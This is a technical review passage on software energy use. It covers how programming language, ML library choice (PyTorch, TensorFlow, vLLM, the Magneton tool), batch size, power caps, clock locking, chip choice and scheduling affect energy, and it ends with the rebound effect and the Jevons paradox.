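Average power varied so much in the ranking mainly because some programs used one core and others used four. On the permutation problem fannkuch-redux, Perl took 249 seconds and Lua took 635, but Perl used a third more energy. *Energy Efficiency of Programming Languages*, the Computer Language Benchmarks Game's reply to both research teams, gives the processor time for similar runs, in which the Perl program kept four cores busy and the Lua program kept one busy. In the 2017 measurements, Perl drew about 45 watts and Lua drew 13. This apparent example of a faster language using more energy therefore compared a parallel program with a sequential one.

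In the ranking, C++ appears to use 34% more energy than C and take 56% longer, although nearly any C program is also a C++ program and the same compiler handles both. Van Kempen and colleagues traced the whole gap to one text-search problem. The C program used the PCRE library, while the C++ program used Boost, which made it 8.9 times slower in their tests. When they compiled the C programs as C++, with minor changes to some, the results were identical. According to the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, C++'s median running time in the original data was only 1.03 times C's, and the outlier disappeared from a later study after volunteers contributed a C++ program that used a newer version of PCRE.

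TypeScript, which adds type declarations to JavaScript and runs on the same software, appears to use 4.8 times as much energy as JavaScript. Van Kempen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the programs using different numbers of processor cores. On a fractal-drawing problem, the JavaScript program used 28 cores on average and the TypeScript program used only one, so it ran 21 times slower.

The 2017 table points to another cause. On fannkuch-redux, TypeScript took 15 times as long as JavaScript, but the two programs drew 13 and 12 watts, while the parallel C program drew 36. Both must have been running on about one core, so they must have differed in some other way. By the paper's averages, this problem accounts for at least two thirds of the difference in running time between the two languages. Van Kempen and colleagues got equal performance when they ran the JavaScript programs as TypeScript,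 so the language itself wasn't the cause.

They conclude that the choice of language implementation has "no significant impact on energy consumption beyond execution time". Language still matters because it affects running time: an interpreted loop that takes 70 times as long as a compiled one uses about 70 times the energy. The ranking is therefore mostly a ranking of speed, distorted by differences between the programs. The Computer Language Benchmarks Game makes much the same point by asking whether language implementation has a significant impact after all. It also objects that Pereira and colleagues never blamed syntax for the differences, and that they wrote that compilers and libraries strongly affect performance.

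### What Python does without its libraries, and with them

For numerical loops, the factor of 76 may be too low. In *Behind Python*, Licona-Luque, Bosques-Palomo and colleagues (2026) wrote five algorithms from scratch in six languages, including k-means, which sorts data into groups, and a small neural network. Every version used the same pseudo-random numbers, and the outputs matched. C and C++ were equally fast, Rust took 9% longer, Julia took 3.3 times as long as C, and Go took 5 times as long. Python took 315 times as long on average, ranging from 149 times on a genetic algorithm to 463 times on k-means. C finished k-means in 0.7 seconds, and Python took five and a half minutes. They measured time, not energy, but the energy ratios would be similar at constant power.

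This comparison is more careful than the 2017 ranking because every language does the same work. But it uses Python in a way that most machine learning programmers avoid. They instead call a library such as NumPy, which does arithmetic on whole tables of numbers in compiled code. Van Kempen and colleagues multiplied two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices with NumPy and with a simple three-loop program in C++. NumPy was 84 times as fast and used 44 times less energy.

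Energy use fell by less than running time because NumPy drew more power, about 1.9 times as much by those figures. The team's server draws almost exactly that much more power with all cores busy than with one, so NumPy was probably using all of them. Spreading work over more cores usually saves energy on that server. Doubling the number of busy cores raises power by at most 13%, so it saves energy if the program runs more than 13% faster.

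Python did better than C++ in this comparison because NumPy's matrix multiplication is itself compiled code that experts have tuned for the processor. A C++ programmer can call the same kind of library. The quality of the code doing the arithmetic can therefore matter more than the language of the program that calls it.

### Seven algorithms in five languages

Two studies have tested languages on machine learning itself. Marini, Pampaloni and colleagues (2025) compared five languages in *Green AI: Which Programming Language Consumes the Most?* They ran seven classical algorithms, such as decision trees and logistic regression, on three small datasets of 150 to about 4,900 records. They took the algorithms from popular libraries, including scikit-learn for Python and mlpack for C++. They measured training and inference separately with CodeCarbon on a computer with an Apple M2 chip, repeated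 each combination 30 times and took the median.

R used 37 times as much energy as C++ in training, and MATLAB used 54 times as much as Java in inference. (One passage attributes the figure of 54 to R, but the table shows it is MATLAB's.) The languages also ranked differently by energy use in training and inference. Marini and colleagues conclude that language has a considerable effect, but suggest that the implementation of an algorithm may matter more.

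The paper's table supports the suggestion better than it supports the large ratios. The checks below are not in the paper and use only arithmetic on its published numbers.

| Language | Training, total | Algorithm using the most | Its share of training | Inference, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 37.08 | Random forest | 37% | 4.75 |
| Java | 152.54 | Random forest | 52% | 2.41 |
| MATLAB | 272.14 | Random forest | 39% | 129.66 |
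| Python | 578.78 | Support vector machine | 63% | 84.58 |
| R | 1,401.23 | Logistic regression | 71% | 96.02 |

The differences in training energy between R, Python and C++ reflect particular pieces of code more than the languages themselves, because leaving out one algorithm changes them so much. R used 37 times as much energy as C++ overall, but 11.5 times as much without logistic regression, which made up 71% of R's total. For individual algorithms, R's ratio to C++ ranged from 522 for logistic regression to 0.24 for k-nearest neighbours. Leaving out the support vector machine lowers Python's ratio to C++ from 15.6 to 6.6, and Python used less energy than C++ to train decision trees and k-nearest neighbours.

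Java's inference figures look wrong for a different reason. All seven lie between 0.33 and 0.36, although the algorithms do very different amounts of work. K-nearest neighbours usually compares each new record with many stored ones, while naive Bayes evaluates a short formula. Four of Java's training figures are also between 0.33 and 0.38. Most likely, these figures reflect either a fixed overhead in each measurement or the smallest amount the sensor could register. Either way, the 54-fold ratio between MATLAB and Java does not reflect the energy used by Java's calculations.

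The unit must be wrong too. According to the caption, the figures are joules multiplied by ten million, which would put R's training total at 0.00014 joules. A computer drawing 10 watts uses that much in 14 millionths of a second. The paper estimates that the experiment emitted 42.9 grams of CO2, which implies about 390,000 joules at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the table's figures over the 30 repetitions add up to less than a hundredth of a joule. CodeCarbon reports energy in kilowatt-hours, so the figures may be in that unit instead of joules. If so, R's training total was about 500 joules and C++'s about 13. This correction would not change the ratios between languages, but switching from R to C++ would save just 0.14 watt-hours for all seven algorithms on all three datasets.

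The study also didn't always compare the same algorithm across languages. For AdaBoost, which combines many weak models into a strong one, the C++ figure comes from XGBoost, a library for a related but different method. The Java version of naive Bayes came from OpenCV, whose core is written in C++. Energy was the only outcome the study measured, so it can't show whether the models were equally accurate.

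### Python against R

In *Who Wins the Race?*, Chattaraj, Chimalakonda and colleagues (2025) compared Python's scikit-learn with R packages on datasets of 48,842 to 1,458,644 records. They tested five regression algorithms, which predict numbers, and five classification algorithms, which predict categories, in both training and inference. They measured energy use on a server with Intel's RAPL counters and repeated each of the 60 comparisons ten times. By their count, R used less energy in 16 of the 30 regression comparisons, and Python used less in 23 of the 30 classification comparisons. They conclude that neither language is better for every task.

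That conclusion may well be true, but the tables behind it have serious problems. Chattaraj and colleagues did not make the checks below. One row shows Python training a linear regression on the middle dataset in 0.019 seconds and using 1,021 joules. Dividing joules by seconds, as in the earlier test, gives 54 kilowatts for a processor that Intel rates at 150 watts. On the smallest dataset, the same algorithm also took 0.019 seconds but used 1.07 joules, which gives a plausible 56 watts. A thousandfold error would explain the larger figure, but Chattaraj and colleagues present as a finding an 829-fold increase in Python's energy use between the two datasets.

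Python's decision trees and support vector machines also have nearly the same results. On the largest dataset, training took 2,309 seconds and 113,038 joules for the decision tree, and 2,301 seconds and 113,089 joules for the support vector machine. On the smallest dataset, the results nearly match for both training and inference. Yet the two algorithms are very different, and a random forest, which trains many decision trees, took only 114 seconds to train on the largest dataset. The script probably ran the support vector machine under both names. If so, R's apparent advantage of up to 99.5% in training decision trees for classification is an error.

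These rows decide who wins. The next table adds up the processor energy for training the classification algorithms on the largest dataset.

| Algorithms included | Python | R | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 231,692 J | 1,485,280 J | Python, by 84% |
| Without support vector machines | 118,603 J | 88,698 J | R, by 25% |
| Without support vector machines or decision trees | 5,565 J | 87,777 J | Python, by 94% |

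There is good reason to leave out the support vector machine, because R's figure for it implies a power draw of about 6 kilowatts. But even the last row isn't reliable, because R's figure for logistic regression still implies 428 watts.

Chattaraj and colleagues repeated the comparison with Python code written without scikit-learn. They say that it confirmed the pattern in 59 of 60 cases, but their summary tables show five changes of winner. The R results should be the same in both sets of tables. The running times match, but for four regression algorithms on the largest dataset, R's training energy differs by exactly 25,000, 30,000, 35,000 and 40,000 joules. New measurements would be unlikely to produce such round differences with identical running times. Whatever the cause, someone should check the figures against the raw data before using them to choose a language.

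The comparison would be difficult even with perfect measurements. According to the paper, R's decision-tree package prunes its trees while scikit-learn's does not, R's support vector package rescales the data by default, and the neural network packages have different default settings. A programmer might save more energy by changing those settings within one language than by switching to the other.

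### Deciding what to rewrite

Language affects energy mainly through running time, so it is useful to know how much of its time an existing program spends outside compiled code. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, can measure this. Some Python profilers, such as Scalene, separate time spent in Python itself from time spent in compiled libraries. The profile should come from a typical job, not a short test.

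At constant power, the saving from a rewrite is:

**share of energy saved = share of time rewritten × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)**

A program that trains a model with a compiled library might spend 2% of its time in Python's interpreter, while one that cleans text with Python loops might spend 60% there.

| Time in the interpreter | Saving if that part becomes 10 times faster | 72 times faster | Upper limit |
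|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.97% | 2% |
| 60% | 54% | 59.2% | 60% |

Rewriting the training program can save at most 2% of its running time, because the other 98% is already spent in compiled code, which would not change if the lines that call it were translated into C++. Applying the factor of 72, which is Python's running time relative to C in the 2017 ranking, to the whole program would wrongly predict a saving of more than 98%. For the text-cleaning program, rewriting the loops saves more than half the time. The table also shows that the choice between fast languages matters little, because even for the text-cleaning program a 72-fold speed-up saves only about five percentage points more than a 10-fold one.

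Interpreted code's share of a program's running time can overstate its share of the energy. Interpreted Python code usually runs on one core, while a compiled library may use them all. On the server that van Kempen and colleagues measured, the processors drew about 1.9 times as much power with every core busy as with one. If the compiled code in the text-cleaning program used every core during its 40% of the running time, the interpreted code would take 60% of the time but only 44% of the energy, so rewriting it could save at most 44%. The shares of time and energy can differ more when an accelerator does most of the computation.

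Programmers can reduce a program's energy use without switching languages. Installing a newer version of the interpreter takes the least work, followed by replacing a loop with a call to a library such as NumPy. If no library is suitable, a compiler for Python may help. Stoico and colleagues tested eight compilers on seven problems from the Benchmarks Game, using programs that ran on one core without outside libraries. Codon cut energy use by 95% on average, and PyPy and Numba by 87%. Numba needs a short marker above each function and some type declarations. Other compilers were less reliable. On n-body, a physics simulation, Mypyc, Nuitka and Cython raised energy use by 48%, 55% and 69%.

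Even a good compiler saves little when most of the work is already compiled. PyPy was about ten times as fast as CPython in those tests, but only 1.25 times as fast in van Kempen and colleagues' tests on problems from the same website. This is probably because van Kempen's programs were the fastest available, and some already used outside libraries.

Sometimes a program has to be written in C++ or Rust, for instance when it runs on a small device with no room for an interpreter. The code may not be any longer than in Python. Licona-Luque and colleagues wrote the same five algorithms in 406 lines of Python, 406 of C, 397 of C++ and 474 of Rust. But line counts leave out most of the work. The team has to build the compiled part for every type of machine it uses, test that both languages exchange data correctly and keep someone available who knows both. Marini and colleagues likewise warn against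 moving whole programs to another language to save energy, because the result may be too hard to maintain.

As a rough budget, suppose a rewrite takes 40 hours, then ten hours of maintenance a year for three years, and costs $100 an hour, or $7,000 in total. At $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, it must save about 41,000 kilowatt-hours to pay for itself in electricity. If each server draws 500 watts around the clock, the 60% case breaks even with about five servers and the 2% case with about 160. A team that rents machines at $1 an hour saves rent, which is worth much more than the electricity, so it breaks even with less than half of one machine's time in the 60% case and with 14 machines in the 2% case.

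Almost any rewrite soon saves more energy than the programmer's laptop used while it was being written. Seventy hours on a 45-watt laptop use 3.2 kilowatt-hours. The rewrite that saves 60% recovers this once the original program would have used 5.3 kilowatt-hours, and the one that saves 2% recovers it at 160 kilowatt-hours. The programmer's time is the scarce resource, and hours spent on a 2% saving could instead go to choosing a smaller model or a better batch size. The 70 hours are easier to justify for a programmer who writes a popular library, because they reduce the energy used by every program that calls it.

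A coding agent can do some of the work, but it also uses energy. Vartziotis and colleagues studied one engineer's agent, which used between 1 and 25 kilowatt-hours a week. The resulting code may also be no better than the original. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a review of published studies, describes a study in which generated C++ and Python used substantially more energy than human-written code on tasks that kept the processor busy. Asking for energy-efficient code gave worse results on all three Python tasks. In another study, better algorithms cut the energy use of Java sorting code by up to 95% without a change of language. The review found no language that was consistently the most efficient. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, reports time and energy separately for every program, so users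 can see where a faster program doesn't use less energy.

The new version must produce the same outputs as the original on the same inputs, and both need measuring on the same machine. It is then worth running the profiler again. If the text-cleaning loops became 72 times faster, they now take about 2% of the program's running time, and further work on them would save almost nothing.

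## Choosing the library, the serving software and the settings

When a training program spends 98% of its time in a compiled library, a programmer can still save energy by switching libraries or changing the library's settings.

### How the same mathematics uses different energy

A library carries out each step of a model, such as a matrix multiplication, by calling low-level routines, known on GPUs as kernels. Several routines can usually do the same step. The library picks one based on the shape of the data, the chip and its own settings, and sometimes it picks a poor one. Many language models apply a function called GELU to every number between layers. For GPT-2, the Hugging Face Transformers library computed GELU with five kernels in a row, while vLLM used a single kernel that reads less from the GPU's main memory. Pan and colleagues found that the single kernel cut GELU's energy use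 by 77% on average and the whole model's by 14–17%.

Libraries can also copy or rearrange data unnecessarily, or use a slower numerical format than the job requires. They can keep processors waiting, for example when one GPU finishes its share of the work early, or when the CPU repeatedly checks whether the GPU has finished instead of going to sleep.

### PyTorch, TensorFlow and their rivals

Early studies ranked whole libraries. In 2022, Georgiou and colleagues compared the two most popular, PyTorch and TensorFlow, in both training and inference. Alizadeh and Castor (2024), in *Green AI: A Preliminary Empirical Study*, looked only at inference but added a third library, MXNet, and ONNX Runtime, which runs models from other libraries after they are converted to a common format. On a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 3070, they classified 10,000 images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, and 25,000 film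 reviews with the language model BERT. The table gives the combined energy use of the CPU and GPU in joules, after subtracting idle power.

| Model and batch size | PyTorch | TensorFlow | MXNet | PyTorch model in ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, 1 | 1,602 | 5,068 | 1,523 | 1,019 |
| MobileNet, 64 | 543 | 851 | 564 | 595 |
| ResNet-50, 1 | 4,005 | 8,230 | 3,434 | 2,668 |
| ResNet-50, 64 | 1,289 | 1,723 | 1,273 | 1,011 |
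| BERT, 1 | 9,892 | 11,530 | 15,179 | 4,750 |
| BERT, 64 | 2,881 | 8,849 | 5,488 | 1,767 |

No library used the least energy in every test. TensorFlow used the most on images because it ran much of the work on the CPU, but MXNet used the most on film reviews processed one at a time. Converting the PyTorch models to ONNX halved BERT's energy use at batch size 1 but raised MobileNet's by 10% at batch size 64.

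Some of the differences between the three libraries may come from the models, because each library's developers trained their own. ResNet-50 was 80% accurate in PyTorch and 71% in TensorFlow. The ONNX comparison is fairer because conversion left accuracy unchanged. The tested library versions, such as PyTorch 1.12, are now old, so the table is a poor guide to today's libraries.

Differences in energy use between libraries can be much larger on a new kind of chip that few programmers have tuned their code for. In *Exploring energy consumption of AI frameworks on a 64-core RV64 Server CPU*, Malenza, Targa and colleagues (2025) tested a server processor based on RISC-V, an open chip design. PyTorch used 2.4 times as much energy on ResNet-50, and 20 times as much on MobileNet, as TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for small devices.

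The factor of 20 is rough. The energy readings came from a smart plug and appear to be in whole watt-hours, which is coarse for a job that used little more than one watt-hour. Calculating the energy from the study's average power and running time instead gives a factor of about 16.

Malenza and colleagues suspect the cause is the routines each library used for its arithmetic. In their tests, PyTorch used OpenBLAS, a general library for matrix arithmetic, while TensorFlow Lite used XNNPACK, which Google wrote for neural networks. PyTorch took 668 seconds to classify 1,000 images with MobileNet, a network designed for phones, but 614 seconds with the far larger VGG-16, so the amount of arithmetic can't explain the result. They didn't test their explanation by swapping the routines, and their result doesn't apply to PyTorch on ordinary processors or GPUs.

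### Magneton

Ranking libraries doesn't show a developer what to fix. Pan and colleagues built Magneton to find the responsible code. They first published it in December 2025 and later revised it. It runs two programs on the same task and looks for parts where one uses more energy than the other. In one comparison, Transformers used up to 2.97 times as much energy as SGLang to serve the same model, Llama 3 8B, with the same requests. Magneton breaks such a difference down in six steps:

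1. It records each program as a graph of operations, linked by the tables of numbers that pass between them.
2. It looks for tables that hold the same data in both graphs. The programs may store the data in a different order, so Magneton compares the tables' singular values, a set of numbers that stays the same when rows or columns change places.
3. It uses the matching tables as cut points. The operations between two cut points should do the same job in both programs, even if one program needs three operations and the other needs one. Magneton keeps cutting until it finds no smaller matches.
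4. It measures the energy of each matched part, repeating short operations until the sensor's reading settles.
5. It flags a part that differs from its counterpart by at least 10% in energy, provided that the more efficient version is no more than 1% slower and gives results within 1%.
6. It traces the calls that led to each program's GPU kernels and finds the last function the two have in common. It then reruns both programs to see which variable sent them different ways, and follows that variable back to a setting that a developer can change.

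For GPT-2, Magneton compared 757 operations in vLLM with 408 in Transformers and found 71 matching pairs of parts in 0.17 seconds.

Pan and colleagues open with three cases of waste that developers had already reported. In one, two GPUs train a model together on different shares of the data. When one GPU runs out of data, PyTorch's Join function makes it keep sending tables of zeros so that the other GPU's exchanges can finish. In a test where one GPU had 33% more batches than the other, letting the finished GPU go idle cut total energy by about 23% without changing training time or accuracy. Pan and colleagues later report, in a table, a saving of only 7.0% for what appears to be the same problem, so the benefit probably depends heavily on how uneven the shares are.

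One layer in Transformers multiplies two matrices and adds a third in a single combined call. Combining steps usually saves energy, but for large 16-bit matrices this call used 10% more energy than separate multiplication and addition, and took the same time. Nvidia's library had picked a kernel that read more from memory. The extra reads probably took place while the chip was busy with arithmetic, so they used energy without causing a delay.

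The third case is a setting in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Nvidia chips can multiply faster in a slightly less precise format called TF32. PyTorch used to turn TF32 on by default but stopped in version 1.12, and Stable Diffusion didn't turn it back on, although the lower precision hardly affects its images. Leaving it off made the program slower and raised its energy use by 12.5%.

Magneton diagnosed 15 of 16 known cases of wasted energy, and fixing them saved 13.6% of the energy on average. A few large savings raised that average, and the median was 7.7%. Pan and colleagues found some of the cases by searching for words such as "redundant" and "waste", so neither figure shows how much energy an ordinary program wastes. Magneton missed the case in which a CPU was busy waiting, because the waiting hardly affected the GPU's energy use.

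It also found eight new cases, seven of which developers have confirmed. Fixing them cut the energy used by the affected workload by between 8.7% and 85.5%, though that workload could be much smaller than a whole model. Two of the cases show why ranking libraries is difficult. PyTorch and TensorFlow both wasted energy on convolution, the filtering step in image networks, but each did so with the data in a different order.

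Magneton can't find waste that both programs share, or waste that the test inputs don't trigger. A programmer can use the same idea without the tool by running the same job in two programs and measuring both.

### When faster means greener

A faster program saves energy unless its power rises enough to cancel the time saved. In the Join and matrix cases, power differed but time did not, so measuring time alone would have missed the waste. PyTorch's profiler, which measures time, could analyse 12 of the 16 known cases. It ranked the wasteful operation among the three slowest in only three of those.

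Running time is still a good guide to large differences in energy use on one machine. Across all of Alizadeh and Castor's tests, time and energy had a rank correlation of 0.99, so sorting the results by either gives nearly the same order. Time is a less reliable guide to the size of the difference. On single images with MobileNet, TensorFlow took ten times as long as MXNet but used only 3.3 times as much energy, because it left the GPU mostly idle. Time tracks energy best on machines that draw nearly as much power at rest as at work. The RISC-V server drew 83 watts at rest and 89 to 118 while running models, so its energy use followed running time closely.

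The rule often fails when the extra speed comes from adding hardware. Fernandez and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU and then on four, processing one request at a time. Using four GPUs cut the delay by 61% but raised energy use by 55%.

A programmer can therefore use running time to find a program that wastes half its energy, but needs an energy meter to find the last 10 or 20% that could be saved.

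### Batch size and concurrent users

Batch size usually matters more than any other setting. In Caravaca and colleagues' test of Llama 405B, batching 100 prompts cut the energy per prompt 36-fold but nearly doubled the wait. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that increasing the batch from one request to 32 cut the energy per token more than 20-fold for models of about 4 billion parameters. The savings are smaller for a service that already batches requests.

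The operator can choose the longest acceptable delay and then pick the setting that uses the least energy within it. Chung and colleagues did this in their ML.ENERGY benchmark for a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B. They allowed 100 milliseconds per token, or about 7.5 words a second, which is fast enough for most readers. The best setting took 77 milliseconds per token and used 44% less energy than the fastest one. Part of the saving may come from the choice of chip, since the settings compared included two kinds of GPU. For an image generator with a five-second limit, the same method saved 21%.

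The batch size in the settings is only a maximum. The number of requests in progress is, on average:

**requests in progress = arrivals per second × seconds per request**

If two requests arrive each second and each takes ten seconds, about 20 are in progress at once, so raising the maximum number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 256 changes nothing. Sending the requests to fewer machines and switching off the rest would help more. In one of the 123 studies reviewed in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026), adjusting the number of running machines to demand saved 43.8% and still met the service's limits on delay.

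Setting the maximum too high can waste energy. When memory runs out, the server has to set some requests aside and resume them later. Chung and colleagues deliberately overloaded a server and found that energy per answer generally rose with the overload. Moving the interrupted requests' data to the CPU's memory used less energy than deleting and recomputing it.

Serving software can also keep batches full. In a fixed batch, short answers finish early and leave their places empty until the longest answer is done. Continuous batching fills each free place immediately with a new request. Fernandez and colleagues found that this saved energy in large batches, but in small ones the extra scheduling outweighed the benefit. In one study in the review, continuous batching cut energy per token 42-fold but made generation take 3.6 times as long.

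Some settings reduce energy use when a server is quiet but increase it when the server is busy. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Fernandez and colleagues found that this cut energy use by up to 29% at batch sizes of 16 or less, but raised it by 26% at 128, when the chip had no spare capacity for checking drafts.

### Power limits and clock speed

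An operator can also make the chip draw less power. A power cap sets a maximum in watts, and the chip slows its clock when necessary to stay within it. A clock lock fixes the clock speed directly. Some software, such as the energy-measurement tool Zeus, automatically adjusts both the batch size and the chip's power settings during training.

The saving depends on how much longer the job takes:

**energy left = fraction of power left × new time ÷ old time**

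Suppose a power cap lowers a GPU's draw from 300 watts to 210 and the job takes 10% longer. The GPU uses 0.7 × 1.1 = 77% of its former energy, a saving of 23%. But if the rest of the server draws a steady 200 watts, total power falls only from 500 watts to 410. The whole machine then uses 0.82 × 1.1 = 90% of its former energy, a saving of 10%.

Masthan Ali and colleagues reviewed studies of power caps that reported energy savings of 22–35%, with jobs taking 5–22% longer. Ma and colleagues, however, found that caps often do nothing while a model writes its answer. They tested small models on an Nvidia H200, a chip rated at 700 watts. With one request and 1,000 tokens of output, the chip spent so much time waiting for memory that it drew only 150 to 215 watts, so caps between 280 and 700 watts had no effect.

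Locking the clock worked better, saving 20–32% of the energy used for writing at outputs of up to 4,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, lowering the clock from 1,980 to 780 megahertz usually reduced speed by about 1% or less. With large batches and outputs of 16,000 tokens or more, models with conventional attention needed a faster clock, and the saving fell below 10%. Ma and colleagues ran vLLM in a mode that leaves gaps between kernels, which makes a slow clock less harmful. The saving may be smaller in vLLM's faster mode, which launches kernels in groups.

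*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for services that use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. On the writing GPUs, a carefully chosen cap cut power by 16%, kept delay within the limit and did better than fixed clocks. The paper attributes the disagreement to the level of the cap, because a cap near the chip's rated power has no effect on a chip that is waiting for memory.

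A cap can also be too low. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, each GPU drew about 420 watts while handling one reasoning request at a time. A 400-watt cap didn't slow the GPUs, but a 300-watt cap cut their speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the energy per token 2.5-fold. When the same machine served four requests a second, the 300-watt cap used 4% less energy per token than the 400-watt one. The operator should therefore try several caps under normal traffic and measure the whole server's energy use each time.

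### The choice of chip

Newer chips usually do the same work with less energy. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 with the older H100 at equal limits on delay. For language models, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The median saving was 15% for images and 4% for video. The H100 sometimes used less energy when the limit on delay was tight or when the model was too small to use the B200's full capacity.

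A chip with a lower power rating can use more energy for the same work. In the tests by Caravaca and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B used 0.18 watt-hours per prompt on two small L4 chips and 0.08 on one H100, although the H100 is rated at 700 watts. Using more chips than a model needs usually wastes energy, as with Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs. But if the model barely fits in one chip's memory, a second chip can make room for a larger batch. In one of Chung and colleagues' tests, one GPU could hold a batch of 64, while two could hold 2,048 and used less energy.

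Replacing a working chip also means manufacturing a new one. Suppose a GPU and its share of the server draw 0.7 kilowatts around the clock, and a new chip would use 35% less electricity. If manufacturing emits 463 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per GPU, as the BLOOM study estimates, the new chip would offset those emissions in about seven months at the US average carbon intensity of 384 grams per kilowatt-hour. On the French grid that powered BLOOM, at 57 grams, it would take almost four years. Making a newer chip may emit more than this estimate, which would lengthen both periods.

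### Your own machine or a shared data centre

A personal computer usually serves one person, so it can't share each reading of a model's parameters among many users. Adolf estimated the energy per token on Apple's Mac Studio computers by dividing the power Apple measured by their speed. The newest, with an M5 Ultra chip, drew up to 300 watts and wrote 19.7 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model, which is about 15 joules per token. A 500-token answer would take 25 seconds and use about 2 watt-hours. The previous version, with an M3 Ultra chip, was slower but drew less power, so it used almost the same energy per token.

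Adolf compares the 2 watt-hours with Altman's average of 0.34 for ChatGPT, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of ChatGPT's models. A better comparison is Qwen 3 32B, which is slightly larger than the model on the Mac and used about 0.15 joules per token on a fully loaded B200. Doubling that to allow for the server and the building gives 0.3 joules, a fiftieth of the Mac's figure. The Mac's figure is too high because it assumes peak power throughout. Adolf also estimates that storing the parameters in 4 bits would cut it by a factor of three to four. Even then, the Mac would use more than ten times as much energy per token as the busy server.

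A company's own server is a good choice only if it is busy. The rented machines that ran BLOOM used about 4 watt-hours per request, mostly while waiting for the next one. Among the university GPUs that Lei and colleagues monitored, an L40S drew about 75 watts more with a program loaded than without. Keeping a model loaded on it for a day without using it would take an extra 1.8 kilowatt-hours, as much as 5,300 average ChatGPT queries by Altman's figure. Anyone who has to run a model locally, for instance to keep data private, can save much of this by unloading it between uses, though the next user then has to wait for it to load.

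A local model can still use less energy if it is much smaller than the model a data centre would have run, as with a small email classifier on a laptop.

### The time and place of running

Moving a job to a cleaner grid or hour cuts its emissions but not its energy use. The saving can be large, since the grid used to train GPT-3 emitted seven times as much carbon per unit of electricity as the one used for BLOOM. Waiting for midday solar power can take half a day, which is fine for retraining a model but not for answering a question. Sending a live request to a distant data centre adds a much shorter delay.

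Masthan Ali and colleagues list several tests of such methods on language models. One scheduler cut emissions by up to 10%. Two systems that routed each request according to its environmental effect cut emissions by 39% and 74%. The 39% system also improved the quality of the answers, so it probably changed the model as well as the location. Another system, SPROUT, has the model give shorter answers when the grid is dirty, which saves energy too.

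These savings may not be real if the scheduler uses average instead of marginal carbon intensity. Waiting can also use energy. On the solar-heavy grid in the earlier example, a 10-kilowatt-hour job saves 3 kilograms of CO2 by waiting from midnight to noon. If the program stays loaded on a GPU drawing 110 watts for those 12 hours, the GPU uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours and emits up to 0.6 kilograms, a fifth of the saving. It is better to load the program just before the job starts.

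### Combining the changes

Fernandez and colleagues compared plain PyTorch on one GPU with a combination of improvements: vLLM, the largest batches that fit in memory, and a feature that launches many kernels at once. Using logs of real requests, they estimated energy savings of 73% for short conversations, 72% for long ones and 38% for programming help. The savings for programming were probably smaller because those requests averaged 2,511 tokens of input and only 23 of output, and reading a long prompt already keeps a chip busy. The estimates assume that the server can group requests freely, so they suit overnight processing better than live chat.

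Suppose a company analyses its customer conversations overnight with plain PyTorch, and its GPUs use 100 kilowatt-hours a night. It switches to vLLM with full batches, lowers the GPUs' clock speed and later buys newer chips. The savings in the table come from Fernandez and colleagues, the lower end of Ma and colleagues' range, and Chung and colleagues' median for the B200.

| Change | Saving | Fraction left | Energy per night |
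|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 100 kWh |
| vLLM with full batches | 72% | 0.28 | 28 kWh |
| Lower clock speed | 20% | 0.80 | 22.4 kWh |
| Newer chips | 35% | 0.65 | 14.6 kWh |

The fractions multiply to 0.28 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.146, so the three changes save about 85%. Each percentage applies only to the energy left after the previous changes, so the savings can't be added (they would total 127%). The new chips save 7.8 kilowatt-hours a night as the last change, but would have saved 35 as the first. So it makes sense to change the software before deciding whether to buy hardware.

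Multiplying also assumes that each change saves the same percentage regardless of the other changes. The lower clock might save only 5% once vLLM has closed the gaps between kernels, which would leave 17.3 kilowatt-hours instead of 14.6. If the company also had too few conversations to fill the newer chips, those chips might save nothing, and the total would then be 26.6 kilowatt-hours. The company can check the savings by measuring again after each change, and by testing its own work on a rented chip before it buys any.

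## Judging whether a saving per task lowers the total

If a company cuts the electricity used by its overnight analysis of customer conversations from 100 kilowatt-hours to 14.6, it keeps the full saving only if it analyses the same number of conversations. If it starts analysing seven times as many because each one now uses less electricity, its total rises to 102.2 kilowatt-hours, slightly more than before.

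### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that disappears because greater efficiency leads to more use:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

Suppose a chatbot uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day and a software change halves the energy per answer. The expected saving is 50 kilowatt-hours. If the service becomes cheaper and people ask 20% more questions as a result, it uses 60 kilowatt-hours, so the actual saving is 40 and the rebound is 20%. If use doubles, the saving disappears and the rebound is 100%.

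When increased use offsets more than 100% of the expected saving, the total rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who studied how better steam engines affected Britain's use of coal. In 1865 he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically means using less of it (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). Better engines made coal power cheaper, so more industries adopted it. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) calls this result "backfire" and reports a long dispute between economists who think it inevitable and others who deny it.

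According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound needs an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand for computation, meaning that people buy more of it when it gets cheaper. Price elasticity measures how strongly they respond. If the price and energy per answer both fall tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, use roughly triples and total energy falls by about two thirds. At an elasticity of 1.2, use rises nearly 16-fold and total energy rises by more than half. As long as price and energy per answer fall by the same proportion, total energy falls when the elasticity is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

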